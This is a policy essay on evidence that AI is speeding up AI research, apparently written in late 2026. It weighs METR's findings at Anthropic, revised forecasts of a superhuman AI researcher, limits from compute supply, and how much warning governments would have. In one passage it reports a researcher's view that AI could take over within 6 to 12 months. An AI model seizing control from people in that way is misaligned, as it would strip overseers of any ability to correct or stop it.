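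Officials may have known more than the public did, since the NSA reportedly examines unreleased models. Congress could also demand the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.)

Warnings may also become less precise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve. A government that waits for a clear measurement could therefore wait longer just as events speed up.

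Governments can respond to a crisis faster if they have used earlier warnings to prepare. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a drug safety bill in April 1961, and it moved slowly for more than a year. On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* reported how an American official had kept thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, off the U.S. market. President Kennedy signed a stronger version of the bill 87 days later. Congress could not have written and passed such a law from scratch that quickly. The AI bills of 2026 might also help Congress act quickly in a crisis, even if it never passes them in their current form.

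AI companies have at least given a general warning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

### How fast research was moving in late 2026

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

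METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The public evidence for this is weaker than METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found persuasive. The speedup falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. That could mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

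Some of the speedup may have come from a one-time improvement in training methods, which can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason before answering. METR similarly thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

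If AI really has doubled the pace, though, it must be helping researchers much more than the word "doubled" suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, shows why in four steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress depends on the square root of each, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
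3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, researchers might need to be about ten times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds it striking that this matches her own estimate, which she calls very uncertain.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, based his estimate on the code Anthropic's staff added per day, which was eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output in every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. His result and the staff polls both suggest a large effect, but they differ too much for either to be a reliable measurement.

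### Forecasters who changed their minds

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later since he began work on *AI 2027*. The dates below come mostly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its later updates. These dates refer to different milestones, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact dates.

| When he made the forecast | What he expected |
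|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 |
| April 2025 | An intelligence explosion in 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI around 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Fully automated coding in mid-2028, instead of late 2029 |
| August 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

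When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. They pushed their forecasts back when progress seemed slower than in the scenario, then began to move them earlier again in spring 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only a small further change and judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

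METR's assessment changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they infer from it that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% in even Kokotajlo's version of their model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

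The simplest of several forecasting methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, and it still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from what staff say about their own speedup gives mid-2028. The full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them depend on the same few months of data from Anthropic.

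These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They estimate how much time a government has to act, without predicting that it will waste that time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in July 2027, a government that took METR's November assessment as its warning would have had about eight months, enough time to issue an executive order and pass an already drafted law.

Other people also changed their minds in November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had written in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was not much faster than its historical rate. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the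 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He thinks people shocked by METR's findings should have believed the companies sooner.

The record of past forecasts gives him some support. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts predicted somewhat slower progress, and company leaders predicted slightly faster progress. What company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18. A government could use that as a rough rule, but it might fail if progress sped up sharply, because it is based on 18 months of steady improvement.

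### Why research might slow down again

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people, including himself, had read too much into them.

Tadepalli's most important point is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but didn't rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. He calculates that if compute for experiments had grown at twice its normal rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. He thinks it probably did grow faster, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more compute.

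A limited supply of chips would make the acceleration in AI progress harder to sustain. A company can run more copies of an AI researcher or train a better one, but all of them need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, making researchers a hundred times as fast while compute grows as usual speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold. If experiments are even harder to replace with clever thinking than that model assumes, progress would eventually reach a ceiling set by the number of chips. Moving chips from serving customers to research gives only a one-time boost, and new chip factories take years to build.

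Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers as fast as they say. He calculates that if the speedup were sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

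The survey usefully checks the informal polls, because people who can answer "12 times" with an emoji may not think much about what it means. But the survey's answers measure only how much newer models add to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and the answers come from a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true speedup is probably higher than the survey implies.

He thinks Google's recovery is further evidence against a decisive feedback loop. Its newest Gemini models have done very well on benchmarks, although he had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better AI to help with their research. He concedes that Google's unreleased models may still be behind.

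He also argues that, later in a takeoff, a superhuman AI researcher might not quickly lead to AI that is better than people at everything else, because that could require data from hospitals, factories or negotiations, which is slow to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same limit. METR measured how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings provide little evidence on this question.

### Which speeds now look more likely

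An eight-week takeoff still looks unlikely. Training a large model can take three months or more, so AI would have to become superintelligent without any new training run of that length. AI Futures Project revised its model in August to make very fast takeoffs less likely, because software improvements often need training before they take effect.

A 45-month takeoff looks less likely than it did a year ago, at least if AI research is the main obstacle. AI already seems to be speeding up progress substantially before any company has a superhuman coder, so the takeoff would start from a faster pace. A takeoff that slow is still quite possible if the hard part is getting from AI research to everything else, or if companies run short of chips for experiments.

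The evidence therefore favors something in between, but it is consistent with both nine months and three years. The difference matters for governments because they could pass, enforce and amend a law like the Atomic Energy Act in three years, but couldn't pass one in nine months.

METR's data cover only one company and mostly well-defined tasks. They show that progress was faster in the past year, but not that it is self-reinforcing. The next few measurements could help settle that. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate in mid-2027, AI's help is probably only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the rate has doubled again, officials who have not already drafted their measures may have to respond with only the powers they hold today.
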